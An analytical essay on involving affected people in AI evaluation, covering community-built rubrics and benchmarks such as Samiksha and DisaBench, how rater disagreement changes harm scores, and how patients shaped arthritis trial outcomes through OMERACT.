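The kappas range from no better than chance to fairly good, even though the percentages look similar. GPT-4o also approved too many pictures of five of the six objects, including 17% of the boats, none of which met the rubric. It judged colours well but shapes poorly. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but it found valid braille in 66% of the notetaker pictures, while the researcher found it in 10%. A developer that relied on GPT-4o as a judge would overrate its model on details that a braille reader would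 notice.

These figures treat one person's judgments for each object as correct. To see how much that mattered, a colleague who had not met the participants applied the same rubrics. The colleague agreed with the original judge on 88 to 100% of pictures for five of the objects, but on only 64% for the guide cane, where GPT-4o had scored 84%. The colleague had taken "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two sections. The saree rubric excluded "heavy embellishments", which the colleague took to mean any embellishment, while the rubric's creator remembered that participants were happy with a patterned gold border.

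The rubrics therefore still relied on things that participants had said but nobody had written down. More rounds of scoring and revision would probably have caught this, and participants could have defined "heavy". Even unfinished, the rubrics were useful for comparing models. By the researchers' labels, 90% of the pictures of guide canes from OpenAI's GPT Image-1 passed, while every picture from Flux.1 Dev failed, whatever the object.

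### A health benchmark from India

People can also help write the questions for a benchmark. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a test of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work in healthcare, then paid 15 native speakers to write 810 questions about the topics that came up. One writer asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever. Another had heard that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if it was true.

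Three language models answered the questions. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model that was also one of the three being tested, rated the answers as automated judges. The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the people's scores (0 means the scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly).

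Part of the gap arises because the judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But the choice of judge also affected which model won. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred the Chinese model Qwen3's answers, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's. Sarvam-M, as a judge, also preferred Qwen3's, so it showed no sign of favouring its own answers. All of them ranked Meta's Llama 3.1 last.

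This does not show that the people were right. Hamna and colleagues deliberately wrote no reference answers, because expert answers would have taken a lot of time and the researchers thought that fixed answers would bring back the institutional bias they were trying to avoid. The raters' opinion is therefore the only standard of truth. That makes sense for a question about how to feed a family who all want different food, but not for one about dengue. The raters judged accuracy from general knowledge, so a fluent answer that repeated a popular myth could have scored well. A doctor could have checked a sample of the medical answers without taking over the rest of the rating.

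The benchmark may also not fully represent the people most at risk from bad advice. The question writers were between 19 and 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had been to university. Poor and rural patients had a say only through the civil-society organisations, which were not paid. Almost any evaluator would choose the four qualities in the rubric, so the community's distinctive contribution is the questions. Hamna and colleagues did not test whether models rank differently on these questions than on a standard medical benchmark, which would have shown how much the questions matter.

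*DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability harms, compares more directly what different measures can detect. Its designers created the categories with disability specialists. They found that models' answers seldom contained open abuse but more often contained pity and bad advice, which toxic-language detectors do not flag. Other benchmark designers are giving language models more of the work. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Claude Opus 5 drafted candidate metrics from experts' submissions and existing benchmarks.

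### What a rubric may leave out

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished a thin description of a wink, which says that an eyelid closed, from a thick one, which says what the wink meant. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue that most tests of how AI depicts cultures are thin. They asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to write prompts about their own cultures and judge the resulting pictures alone. The participants then discussed the pictures in four-hour workshops. The researchers sorted their comments into five dimensions:

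- *Incorrectness* means that an object looks wrong, as when participants could not get a correct picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- *Missingness* is the absence of something expected. One Sri Lankan noted that the pictures never showed beaches, although the country is an island.
- *Specificity* is whether a picture fits a particular subculture. A sari, for instance, may come from the wrong region.
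- *Coherence* is whether the parts belong together. A Pakistani participant objected to women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest.
- *Connotation* is what a picture implies. Participants in Pakistan thought that giving every man a beard repeated a Western stereotype.

Qadri and colleagues say that existing metrics come closest to capturing the first of these. They also give an example of how a metric could mislead if it counted hijabs as a sign of diversity. A woman from Kashmir said that image models seem to add women in hijabs for the sake of diversity, but Muslims are the majority where she lives. A diverse picture of Kashmir would also include Muslim women without hijabs and women who are not Muslim.

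Participants could not always put what was wrong into words that a rubric could use. Some said only that "there's a vibe".

The researchers argue from workshops, though, and did not rate the same pictures with both a standard metric and their five dimensions, so they cannot say how often the two would disagree. Several of the dimensions also look easier to score than the word "thick" suggests. For example, an evaluator could generate a hundred pictures of Pakistani men and count how many have beards. Connotation is harder to score because someone has to notice the stereotype first, but after that the counting is simple.

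Qadri and colleagues treat the participants' interpretation as the standard of truth, and that interpretation can change as they talk. People in one workshop debated whether pictures of their city should show electricity poles and stray cats or a cleaned-up version, and one pointed out that an ambassador would choose differently from a resident. The researchers conclude that no single depiction is correct and that discussion should accompany benchmarks. Their conclusion is persuasive for pictures of city life, though shifting judgments make it harder to compare models over time.

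### Students check the labels on their own talk

Some AI measures classify what people say. Researchers at Stanford University used GPT-5.1 to label sentences from maths lessons as, for example, questions, claims or off-task talk. Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) showed the labels to students and report what happened in *When Youth Enter The Chat*.

The researchers had first validated GPT-5.1's labels in the usual way, against labels made by adults. Six current or former educators labelled five transcripts containing 41,196 utterances, and the researchers treated these labels as correct. They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of its labels that the adults agreed with (precision) and the share of the adults' labels that it found (recall). A perfect score is 1. The adults, without the students, then rewrote some definitions and corrected inconsistencies in their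 own labels, which raised the F1 score for off-task talk from 0.764 to 0.817, for claims from 0.653 to 0.757, and for questions from 0.717 to 0.947.

In the following school year, the first author observed an eighth-grade class seven times and worked closely with four students, two girls and two boys. She interviewed each of them, held two focus groups, and reviewed with them the labels GPT-5.1 had given their own conversations. The students accepted most of the labels but objected to some. Ximena had said while working on a problem that maths made her angry, and GPT-5.1 labelled the remark off-task. She disagreed, because she was "talking about math but not in a good way". Diego had counted aloud, "Sixty. Seventy," which the model labelled a claim. It gave the same label to his remark that the answer felt like twenty-eight, but he said he had only been guessing and asked why there was no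 label for a guess.

The adults defined a claim as a mathematical statement of fact or a conjecture. Counting aloud is neither, so one of Diego's objections was to GPT-5.1 misapplying the definition, an error any careful adult could have spotted. But a guess is a conjecture, so his other objection was to the definition itself. Ximena also disagreed with the definition, since she thought talk about one's feelings towards maths should count as taking part. Objections to the definition are better evidence for involving students, because checking the model against the adults' labels could not have revealed them.

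It is less clear whether the students' objections improved anything. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues do not report adding a label for guesses, revising the definition of off-task talk, or rerunning the model after the students objected. They acknowledge that the students joined only at the validation stage and suggest that young people should help define the labels from the start.

The researchers also report no adult labels for the lines that the students disputed. About a quarter of GPT-5.1's off-task labels were wrong by the adults' standard, so a teacher might well have agreed with Ximena. The students' memory of what they meant is probably the best evidence of their intentions, but few students would want to be recorded as off-task. A revised measure would need to account for both the students' and the teachers' views.

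### Complaints against the Chicago police

In Chicago, volunteers relabelled complaints of police misconduct that the police department had already classified. The person taking each complaint had chosen one primary category for it. The Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface* explains that a complaint could therefore count as an "illegal search" even if the text also described sexual violence. The institute, a Chicago journalism organisation, sued for the full texts, and in 2020 a federal judge ordered the police to release them.

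According to Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches*, more than 200 volunteers met weekly for five months to read documents containing 27,000 complaints from 2011 to 2015. They labelled more than 4,000 complaints, and the data team used the labels to train a machine-learning tool called Judy. HRDAG's *How Machine Learning Makes Visible Gender-Based Violence by Police* (2021) lists some of the categories, including "sexual violation", "home invasion" and "neglect". A complaint could belong to several categories.

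The volunteers' labels were often more serious than the department's summaries. According to HRDAG, volunteers labelled some incidents as sexual assault or rape that the department had described as something routine, such as an improper search. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that police had failed to respond to missing-person reports. This finding was unexpected because the project had begun with sexual violence, and it led to a separate investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

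The labels are judged against the text of the complaint, and neither the volunteers nor the department's staff could tell from that text alone what had happened. The organisations' accounts don't include how many complaints the two sides labelled differently, how often volunteers agreed with one another, or how accurate Judy was. Some of the difference also comes from the format, because a clerk who could choose several categories might have recorded the sexual assault as well as the search.

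The volunteers may not have needed to come from the affected communities. Law students from another city might also have noticed that a complaint described a rape. The case may show the value of labelling by people outside the accused institution as much as the value of local knowledge. Local knowledge probably mattered more for the missing-persons finding, where volunteers had to notice a pattern that nobody had asked them to look for. The project's director, Trina Reynolds-Tyler, had grown up on the city's South Side and worked there as an organiser.

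### Could a language model stand in for affected people?

Finding and paying participants takes time, so some researchers have proposed simulating them with a language model. In health research, Steele and colleagues designed Panelyze, a system that uses Anthropic's Claude to create imaginary patients and generate a debate among them, chaired by an imaginary professional. They present it as a first pass before researchers involve real patients, and as a way to include groups often missing from patient panels.

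Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*. Three of them organise patient involvement for a living and the fourth is a member of the public. They call it a category error to treat a model's text as lived experience. They also point out that groups missing from patient panels are often missing from training data or misrepresented in it, so the simulation is likely to be least reliable for the groups researchers most want to simulate. They argue, too, that researchers learn things and have their assumptions challenged when they talk to patients, and that a simulation would not replace this. These concerns are serious, but Lammons and colleagues did not test Panelyze's output against real patients.

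The category-error argument does not settle whether a model's rubric can be a good measure. If a model's criteria for a picture of a guide cane were the same as blind people's, the rubric would be no worse because the model had never held a cane. But it is hard to know when the criteria are the same. GPT-4o's rubrics for the saree and the notetaker are worded with equal confidence, and a reader who knew neither object could not tell which one to trust. Newer models will probably make fewer such factual mistakes, but somebody who knows the object will still have to check their rubrics.

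Johnson and colleagues suggest showing community members the machine-written rubric and holding full workshops only if those members find serious problems. That would save a lot of work on objects like the saree. Facilitators should still ask people for their own criteria first, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their workshops.

None of these comparisons directly tested simulated people. GPT-4o disagreed with the Indian raters about health advice when it was judging in general, not answering as a young Kannada speaker. A direct test would be fairly easy to run with the guide cane pictures, because the researchers had already described them in writing for the blind participants. A model could play each participant, judge the same descriptions, and list its criteria. Since the real participants often disagreed, the researchers could then check whether the model's verdicts matched a blind participant's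 as closely as another blind participant's did.

Even a model that passed this test could replace people only as a source of information. An imaginary patient cannot give informed assent, refuse to continue, or publish a dissent, so a study with only imaginary participants passes none of the five checks, however accurate it is. A company could also rerun the simulation until a panel approved of its product, and no one from the earlier panels could object. Using a simulated panel to find jargon in a consent form or rehearse a workshop is less worrying, as long as real people see the same material afterwards and can change it.

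## How far affected people agree about what counts as harm

A measure based on affected people's judgments needs a rule for handling disagreements, which are common. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops disagreed on a third of the pictures. In *DisaBench*, the test of disability harms, raters disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers. The published figures show how much the score depends on how the evaluator treats the disputed answers.

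### How disabled people helped to build a benchmark

*DisaBench*, by a team at Microsoft, brought together people with disabilities and specialists in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail. Both groups tried out several models without starting from a list of harms. The team also held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network, so most participants probably had jobs. If each person attended once, they had less than three minutes each to speak, on average.

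Five working sessions then produced twelve categories of harm. The team kept a category only if testers could observe it in models' outputs and disabled contributors recognised it as a harm that mattered. The contributors could in effect veto any category, but they could not keep one that testers had failed to observe. The paper does not report how many contributors made these judgements, or whether any of them came from the workshops.

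Some of the categories are familiar, such as stereotyping, erasure and physically dangerous advice. Less familiar ones include *digital strain*, which covers answers so long or disorganised that they overload a person who has difficulty processing text. Another is *behaviour reinforcement*, as when a person who is afraid to leave the house asks what could go wrong outside and gets a thorough list, which an ordinary rater might well call helpful.

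The team wrote 175 prompts. Ninety-four were adversarial, such as a request for reasons why people with learning disabilities should not be teachers, and 81 were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Three models (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4) produced 525 answers. Two of the four raters, who all had lived experience of disability and included all three authors, labelled each answer harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it.

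### What happened to the disputed answers

The raters scored how harmful each prompt was on a five-point scale, and they agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.632). Some were much stricter than others, with median scores ranging from 2 to 4, but the raters ranked the categories in almost the same order.

They agreed much less about the models' answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged 0.31. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping and lowest on pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18). The pity figure is based on only about 33 answers, so it could easily be 0.2 too high or too low.

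The two raters disagreed on 143 answers, or 27.2%. A fifth person, who had red-teaming experience but no lived experience of disability, labelled these alone, marking 57 harmful and 86 safe. The table compares this with other ways of treating the disputed answers, using counts calculated from the published figures.

| Treatment of the 143 disputed answers | Harmful answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
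| Count them all as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Let the fifth person decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count them all as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

*DisaBench* reports the two middle figures. A company could report any of the four figures and still describe its method truthfully. The three models ranked in the same order under both published methods, with Llama worst and Phi-4 best, so the disagreement matters less for choosing among them than for claiming that a model is safe enough to release.

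Oddly, a benchmark designed around lived experience gave the casting vote to someone without it. The paper reports that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category, and presents this as evidence that lived experience is needed. It is evidence only if the matching raters were right, in which case the 23.6% figure is too low.

Disabled members of the team helped choose the harms, write the prompts, interpret the results and publish them, so the project does better on those four checks than any of the workshops described earlier. It only partly passes the fifth, repeated cycles of use and reflection, because the team alternated between trying models and revising categories but reports no second round after the scoring. For the workshop participants, the project passes none of the five checks, because the team consulted them and then made the decisions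 itself.

The researchers acknowledge that they work for a company that develops AI. They say this gave them access to internal testing tools and safety teams, but also a possible motive, "conscious or not", to define harms in ways the company could deal with. They tried to counter this by basing the categories on what disabled people told them. They will release the prompts and answers but not the labels, to protect the raters' privacy. That is reasonable with so few raters, but it prevents outsiders from investigating why the raters disagreed.

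### Three explanations for low agreement

Dataset builders traditionally assumed that every item had one correct label and that disagreement was noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on labelling sexism in Arabic, recounts how researchers came to doubt this. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, and Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that the disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings.

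Suppose a chatbot tells a disabled woman, "It's amazing that you manage to live alone." One rater labels this harmful and another labels it safe. There are at least three possible explanations:

- *An unreliable instrument.* One rater was tired or careless, and would give a different label next week.
- *A vague definition.* The rubric forbids pity but does not say whether admiring someone for ordinary things counts as pity.
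- *A real difference within the community.* Both raters understand the rubric, but one enjoys the compliment and the other has heard it too often.

The remedy for low agreement among raters depends on its cause. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They recommend retraining raters who make errors and rewriting ambiguous instructions. They also describe items that contain too little information for anyone to label, so researchers have to add context or drop them. According to research they cite, managers tend to treat all low agreement as rater error, and some have refused to pay large numbers of raters when the task was probably at fault.

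Missing information is a particular problem with short texts. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge social media posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21. The researchers conclude that these communities hold varied views, and their interviews with seven of the raters support this. But the raters had no training, and often could not tell who had written a post or why. Specifying the writer's identity made little difference. Agreement on whether to report a post was 0.18 when the writer was specified as a member of the group and 0.15 when specified as an outsider. So the disagreement can't be mainly due to raters not knowing who wrote the posts, although it might be due to uncertainty about what the writers meant.

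Professional training does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists practise using eight five-point scales for 90 minutes, then score 360 chatbot answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. Disagreement was particularly high on answers about suicide and self-harm. Evaluators who replace affected people with experts to avoid disagreement may therefore still encounter it.

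The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot made its limits clear. One, who wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this a difference in values that no amount of discussion of the rubric would remove. That seems right, but the rubric also combined the question of whether an answer contains the reminder with the question of whether it should. Raters could almost certainly agree on the first, and separating the two would make their disagreement about the second more useful.

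### Data that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful step is to ask the same people to judge the same items again after several weeks. Evaluators hardly ever do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a check. One of their interviewees said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Neither the psychiatrists' study nor *DisaBench* reports such a check.

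| Explanation | If the same raters judge again | If researchers clarify the rubric | If raters explain their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable instrument | Many labels change | Agreement improves little | Raters reject some of their own labels |
| Vague definition | Labels may change or stay the same | Agreement rises, and raters accept the new wording | Raters have read a word differently |
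| Real difference | Labels mostly stay the same | Agreement rises only if some raters apply a rule they reject | Raters understand one another and still disagree |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the same idea as a statistical model. The label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on five things:

label = f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

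Here μ_j is the shared meaning of item j, and δ_ij is rater i's own settled reading of it. β_j is how unclear the item is, ρ_i is the rater's general tendency, such as being strict, and σ_ijt is temporary error, such as a lapse of attention. If each rater judges each item only once, researchers cannot distinguish a settled reading from a lapse.

A rater's general tendency to see harm can strongly affect agreement in a small group. In one round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning raters found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. All three agreed on only 39% of the items. Much of the disagreement came from the new rater's lower threshold, but someone who saw only the agreement figure might have blamed the definition of stigma.

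Chew and colleagues tested their model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had said whether one sentence followed from the other and written down their reasons. Two months later, the raters judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When the researchers treated the consensus as correct, the unclear items had about nine times the odds of error. When they counted only labels that the rater later rejected as errors, differences between items almost disappeared and differences between raters were large. Whether error is traced to the items or the raters therefore depends partly on whether one assumes a single truth. Judgments of harm may follow a different pattern from judgments of logic, but an evaluator could use the same design to study them.

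*DisaBench* favours the explanation that disagreement about pity reflects real differences between raters. It argues that vague guidelines cannot be the cause, because the same rubric produced good agreement on physical harm and stereotyping. This argument is weak, because a rubric can be clear about one category and vague about another. The paper's better evidence is that each rater gave the highest scores to categories of harm that matched their own disability, which passing error would not explain.

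But the pattern could also come from differences in what raters know. A blind rater may see that an instruction is dangerous when a rater with dyslexia does not, and the second rater might agree as soon as they heard why. A disagreement about whether a compliment is patronising is different, because it concerns values. A cooperative inquiry could separate the two kinds of disagreement, because its members meet to compare their experiences. Members would label the answers alone, explain their labels to one another, and then label the answers again in private. The discussion should reduce disputes about facts while leaving most disputes about values unresolved.

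The group would have to keep the first set of labels because, as Jafari and colleagues warn, long discussions can end up measuring conformity. Agreement can rise for unclear reasons even without a planned discussion. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time, and their new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.678) than with their own first scores. They had initially been far apart on some of the texts, so some convergence was likely. They may have corrected mistakes or acquired the same habits.

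### Three ways to score the same judgments

Evaluators still need to report a result when a disagreement is real. In an invented example, ten disabled people, three of them blind and seven of them sighted wheelchair users, judge 100 answers from each of two models. Model X gives 30 answers that rely on the colour of buttons. All three blind raters, and nobody else, call these harmful. Model Y gives 10 pitying answers, which only six of the raters, all wheelchair users, call harmful.

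| Way of scoring | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten raters | 0% harmful | 10% harmful |
| Majority of the blind raters | 30% | 0% |
| Majority of the wheelchair users | 0% | 10% |
| Full distribution | 70 answers with no votes for "harmful", 30 with three | 90 answers with no votes, 10 with six |

Under majority vote, none of X's answers count as harmful, although nearly a third are useless to blind people. The result also depends heavily on who is recruited. If there were six blind raters and four wheelchair users, and each group's views stayed the same, 30% of X's answers would count as harmful and none of Y's would. Majority vote is a sensible way to remove occasional errors, but a bad way to handle a minority that consistently disagrees for a good reason.

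Separate scores for each group reveal the problem with X, but the evaluator has to choose the groups in advance, and the figures for small groups are unreliable. A buyer still has to decide whether 30% for blind users is worse than 10% for wheelchair users, but separate scores make that choice visible.

*Keeping the full distribution* of votes avoids having to choose groups, and shows that 30 of X's answers bothered somebody. Averaging the votes gives X 9% and Y 6%, which reverses the ranking by majority vote. But the distribution doesn't show whether three votes out of ten came from the same three blind people every time or from a different three people on each answer. The best report would therefore include both the distribution and the group scores. It could also print raters' reasons where they differ, much as Heron and Reason let any member of an inquiry publish a dissent.

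*GrowLoop* (2026), a method for evaluating conversation, separates the cases on which raters agree from those on which they genuinely differ. Raters were unanimous on only about half of the answers in its test set. This approach would suit a disability benchmark, because a model that tells a blind person to touch a hot pan should fail even if people disagree about whether a compliment is harmful.

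The form of the question also affects the score. Raters usually have to choose "harmful" or "safe" even if they think either label is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. They compared five commercial language models as automated judges of toxic comments. The judge they selected with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable label.

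Better records of disagreement don't necessarily produce better automated judges, and for now they are more useful to people reading the results. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports on classifiers for hateful and offensive posts. Training a classifier on the spread of labels did not significantly improve its performance on posts that divided raters. A classifier designed to model individual raters was less confident when it was wrong about borderline posts, but it was also less accurate on disputed ones.

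### Who speaks for a community

Since the score can depend on who is in the room, recruitment is part of the measurement. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects that involved participants and interviewed five researchers. The researchers usually did the recruiting, most often through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, and several projects did not document how they did it. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. One preferred to approach strangers as well, because staying close to home meant talking to "the same people with the same interests". Another had left out a relevant group because of the paperwork, and later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. (The interviewees were themselves people whom Kim and colleagues already knew.)

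An organisation can vouch for researchers to people who have good reason to distrust them, but its membership then shapes who takes part. Disabled people with jobs may care most about advice on employment, while those who cannot work may care more about benefits or home care. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, so their raters knew a lot about AI. Fifty-four people filled in the first survey and 21 completed the labelling.

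Chance and colleagues say they did not aim for representativeness because no community has a single view that a sample could stand for. They are right that communities disagree, but a representative sample can also show how opinion divides, and a developer needs to know whether a phrase offends 5% of disabled users or 60%. A varied group is better than a typical one for finding harms. An evaluator could therefore use a small, varied inquiry to define harm and a larger random sample to find out how many people share the participants' judgments.

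Harm ratings change when members of the affected group replace outsiders as raters, but members don't always see more harm. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group and half from other people. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. In posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. The paper recommends treating members' labels as the gold standard. The later study of reclaimed slurs, which Christina Chance also worked on, casts doubt on this because members may not agree with one another.

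People also belong to several groups at once, and earlier datasets gave mixed evidence on how much this matters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that age helped predict ratings in a 2021 collection of toxic comments, but demographic details predicted little in a 2023 set of chatbot safety ratings. Agreement was low in both, with alphas of 0.27 and 0.24.

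In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Generation Z (aged 18 to 27) scored 1.04 and Black raters 1.12, but Black members of Generation Z scored about 1.4. East Asian raters aged 44 and over scored 0.83, which means they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. A single label such as "East Asian" may therefore be a poor guide to a person's view of harm, though a combination of labels may be more informative.

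Even so, the differences between broad groups were modest. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. Modest differences can still change which images are flagged. Of the 450 images in the bias category, simulated five-person panels of Black, Latino and South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. Rastogi and colleagues had chosen images that divided earlier raters, so the number would be smaller in an ordinary sample.

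No evaluator can recruit for every combination. Splitting each of those 30 groups by just five types of disability would make 150, and many people have more than one disability. The four raters for *DisaBench* could not cover even the main types, and *DisaBench* acknowledges that its team had no direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing. With a panel that small, evaluators also cannot separate a group's view from one person's. If the only blind rater is the strictest, she may be reporting something that most blind people would notice, or she may just be strict. Adding a second blind rater would help evaluators tell which more than any statistical correction would.

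## What health research shows about patients as research partners

Affected people have only recently begun helping to build AI benchmarks, so nobody knows yet whether the measures they help create will last. But in medicine, patients have had a say in what arthritis trials measure since 2002. Fatigue, a symptom they raised that year, later became a recommended measure.

### From a complaint to a recommended measure

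Around 1990, European and North American trials of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, measured different outcomes. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for trials, reports that this made the results very hard to compare or combine. Specialists met in Maastricht in 1992 to address this problem, and their network, Outcome Measures in Rheumatology (OMERACT), has held a conference about every two years since. According to OMERACT's *Rheumatoid Arthritis Working Group*, the network established a *core set* in 1994, a list of outcomes that every trial of a treatment for the disease should measure.

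Kirwan, Heiberg and colleagues (2003) list seven outcomes in the core set: pain, tender joints, swollen joints, physical function, X-rays, and the overall opinions of the patient and the clinician. Patients supplied some of the data, but doctors and methodologists had decided what to ask them. Regulators and drug companies then adopted the list.

Any way of measuring an outcome also had to pass the "OMERACT filter", which has three parts:

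- *Truth* is another word for validity.
- *Discrimination* means that scores stay steady when nothing has changed and move when a treatment works.
- *Feasibility* means that researchers can use the instrument with the time and money they have.

Eleven patients from seven countries joined OMERACT's sixth conference in 2002. The organisers had found them through personal contacts. In a workshop with 46 other participants, the patients named three important effects of the disease that were missing from the core set: fatigue, disturbed sleep and a loss of well-being. The professionals had listed fatigue among their major concerns at the 1996 conference, along with eight ways to measure it, but had done nothing about it in the six years before the patients insisted that it mattered.

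The eleven hand-picked people could have been unusual, so researchers checked with others. Kirwan, Hewlett and colleagues (2005) report in *Incorporating the Patient Perspective into Outcome Assessment in Rheumatoid Arthritis* that 323 patients at three British centres ranked outcomes drawn from focus groups. Fatigue and well-being ranked just below pain and independence, and above joint symptoms. In a separate study, patients described a fatigue unlike normal tiredness, which could come on without warning and stop them from carrying on with their day. One called it "Wipeout". Most had never discussed it with a clinician because they believed nothing could be done.

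Nineteen patients attended the next conference, where they also influenced ideas about how to measure fatigue. Patients had pointed out that their symptoms changed from day to day, which a weekly or monthly questionnaire would miss. A Norwegian team therefore tested questionnaires on a handheld computer with 30 patients and found that the electronic versions performed much like paper ones. Some people at the conference worried that patients whose hands were getting worse couldn't hold the stylus and would drop out, which would make a treatment look better than it was. The Norwegian team had already made a stylus with a thicker grip. At the end of the conference, 86% of voters agreed that fatigue might deserve a place in the core set after further work.

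### The evidence that persuaded the doctors

The further work was ready by the 2006 conference, where 20 patients and 60 other participants discussed fatigue in a workshop. In *Patient Perspective*, Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues (2007) describe what the participants considered.

A review had found 23 fatigue scales in 71 studies of the disease, and six had adequate evidence of passing the filter. Two small new studies tested whether scores stayed steady. In one, 15 patients on unchanged treatment completed a questionnaire twice, a week apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.854. In the other, 12 patients rated their fatigue on a simple numerical scale twice before starting a new drug, and the correlation was 0.653. Eight published studies showed that fatigue scores changed after treatment with drugs, exercise or cognitive behavioural therapy.

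There was still the possibility that fatigue scores only repeated what the core set already recorded. To find out, the researchers took each measure in turn and calculated how well changes in all the others predicted changes in it. The predictable share is R², and the rest, 1 − R², is what the measure might add. They expressed each measure's unpredicted part as a percentage of the total:

share of measure *k* = 100 × (1 − R²_k) / Σ_j (1 − R²_j)

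For example, if the other measures predict half of the changes in fatigue, its unpredicted part is 0.5. If the unpredicted parts of all seven measures add up to 2.5, fatigue's share is 20%.

| Data from | Patients | Fatigue's share | Share if all measures were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 53 | 22% | 14% |
| Bristol | 24 | 27% | 14% |
| North America | 1,043 | 13% | 12.5% |

Fatigue therefore added about as much as a typical core measure in the large dataset, and more in the two small ones. This is good evidence that fatigue was not redundant, but it is weaker than it looks because random error is also unpredictable. A purely random measure would have had the largest share of all. Kirwan and colleagues recognized this problem and wrote that an R² near zero would make them doubt that fatigue was part of the disease at all. But they published only the shares, so readers cannot check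 R².

In the conference vote, 89% agreed that trials should measure fatigue "whenever possible", in addition to the core set. The patients had the same voting rights as everyone else but were far too few to produce that majority, so most of the professionals must have been convinced. Later accounts make the result sound stronger. Kirwan, Ueffing and Welch write that fatigue was "added" to the core set, as do Kirwan and de Wit (2011) in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, although the motion recommended measuring it alongside the set and only where possible.

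Kirwan and de Wit also report that trials now widely measure fatigue, though both helped run the patient workshops and so are not neutral. Agreeing on the best instrument for measuring it has taken much longer than agreeing to measure it. OMERACT's *Foundational Domains Task Force Working Group* reports that in 2025 the group was still finalising its choice of instruments for fatigue, pain and physical function.

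OMERACT's patients had more authority than the participants in most of the AI workshops. They helped set the question, voted on what to measure, discussed the evidence and co-wrote some of the reports. In 2002 they decided to write their own account of the conference. The conferences resemble the repeated cycles of a cooperative inquiry, but researchers did most of the work between them, which Kirwan and de Wit list as a remaining problem. OMERACT was also not a cooperative inquiry in Heron and Reason's sense, because the doctors were not studying their own experience.

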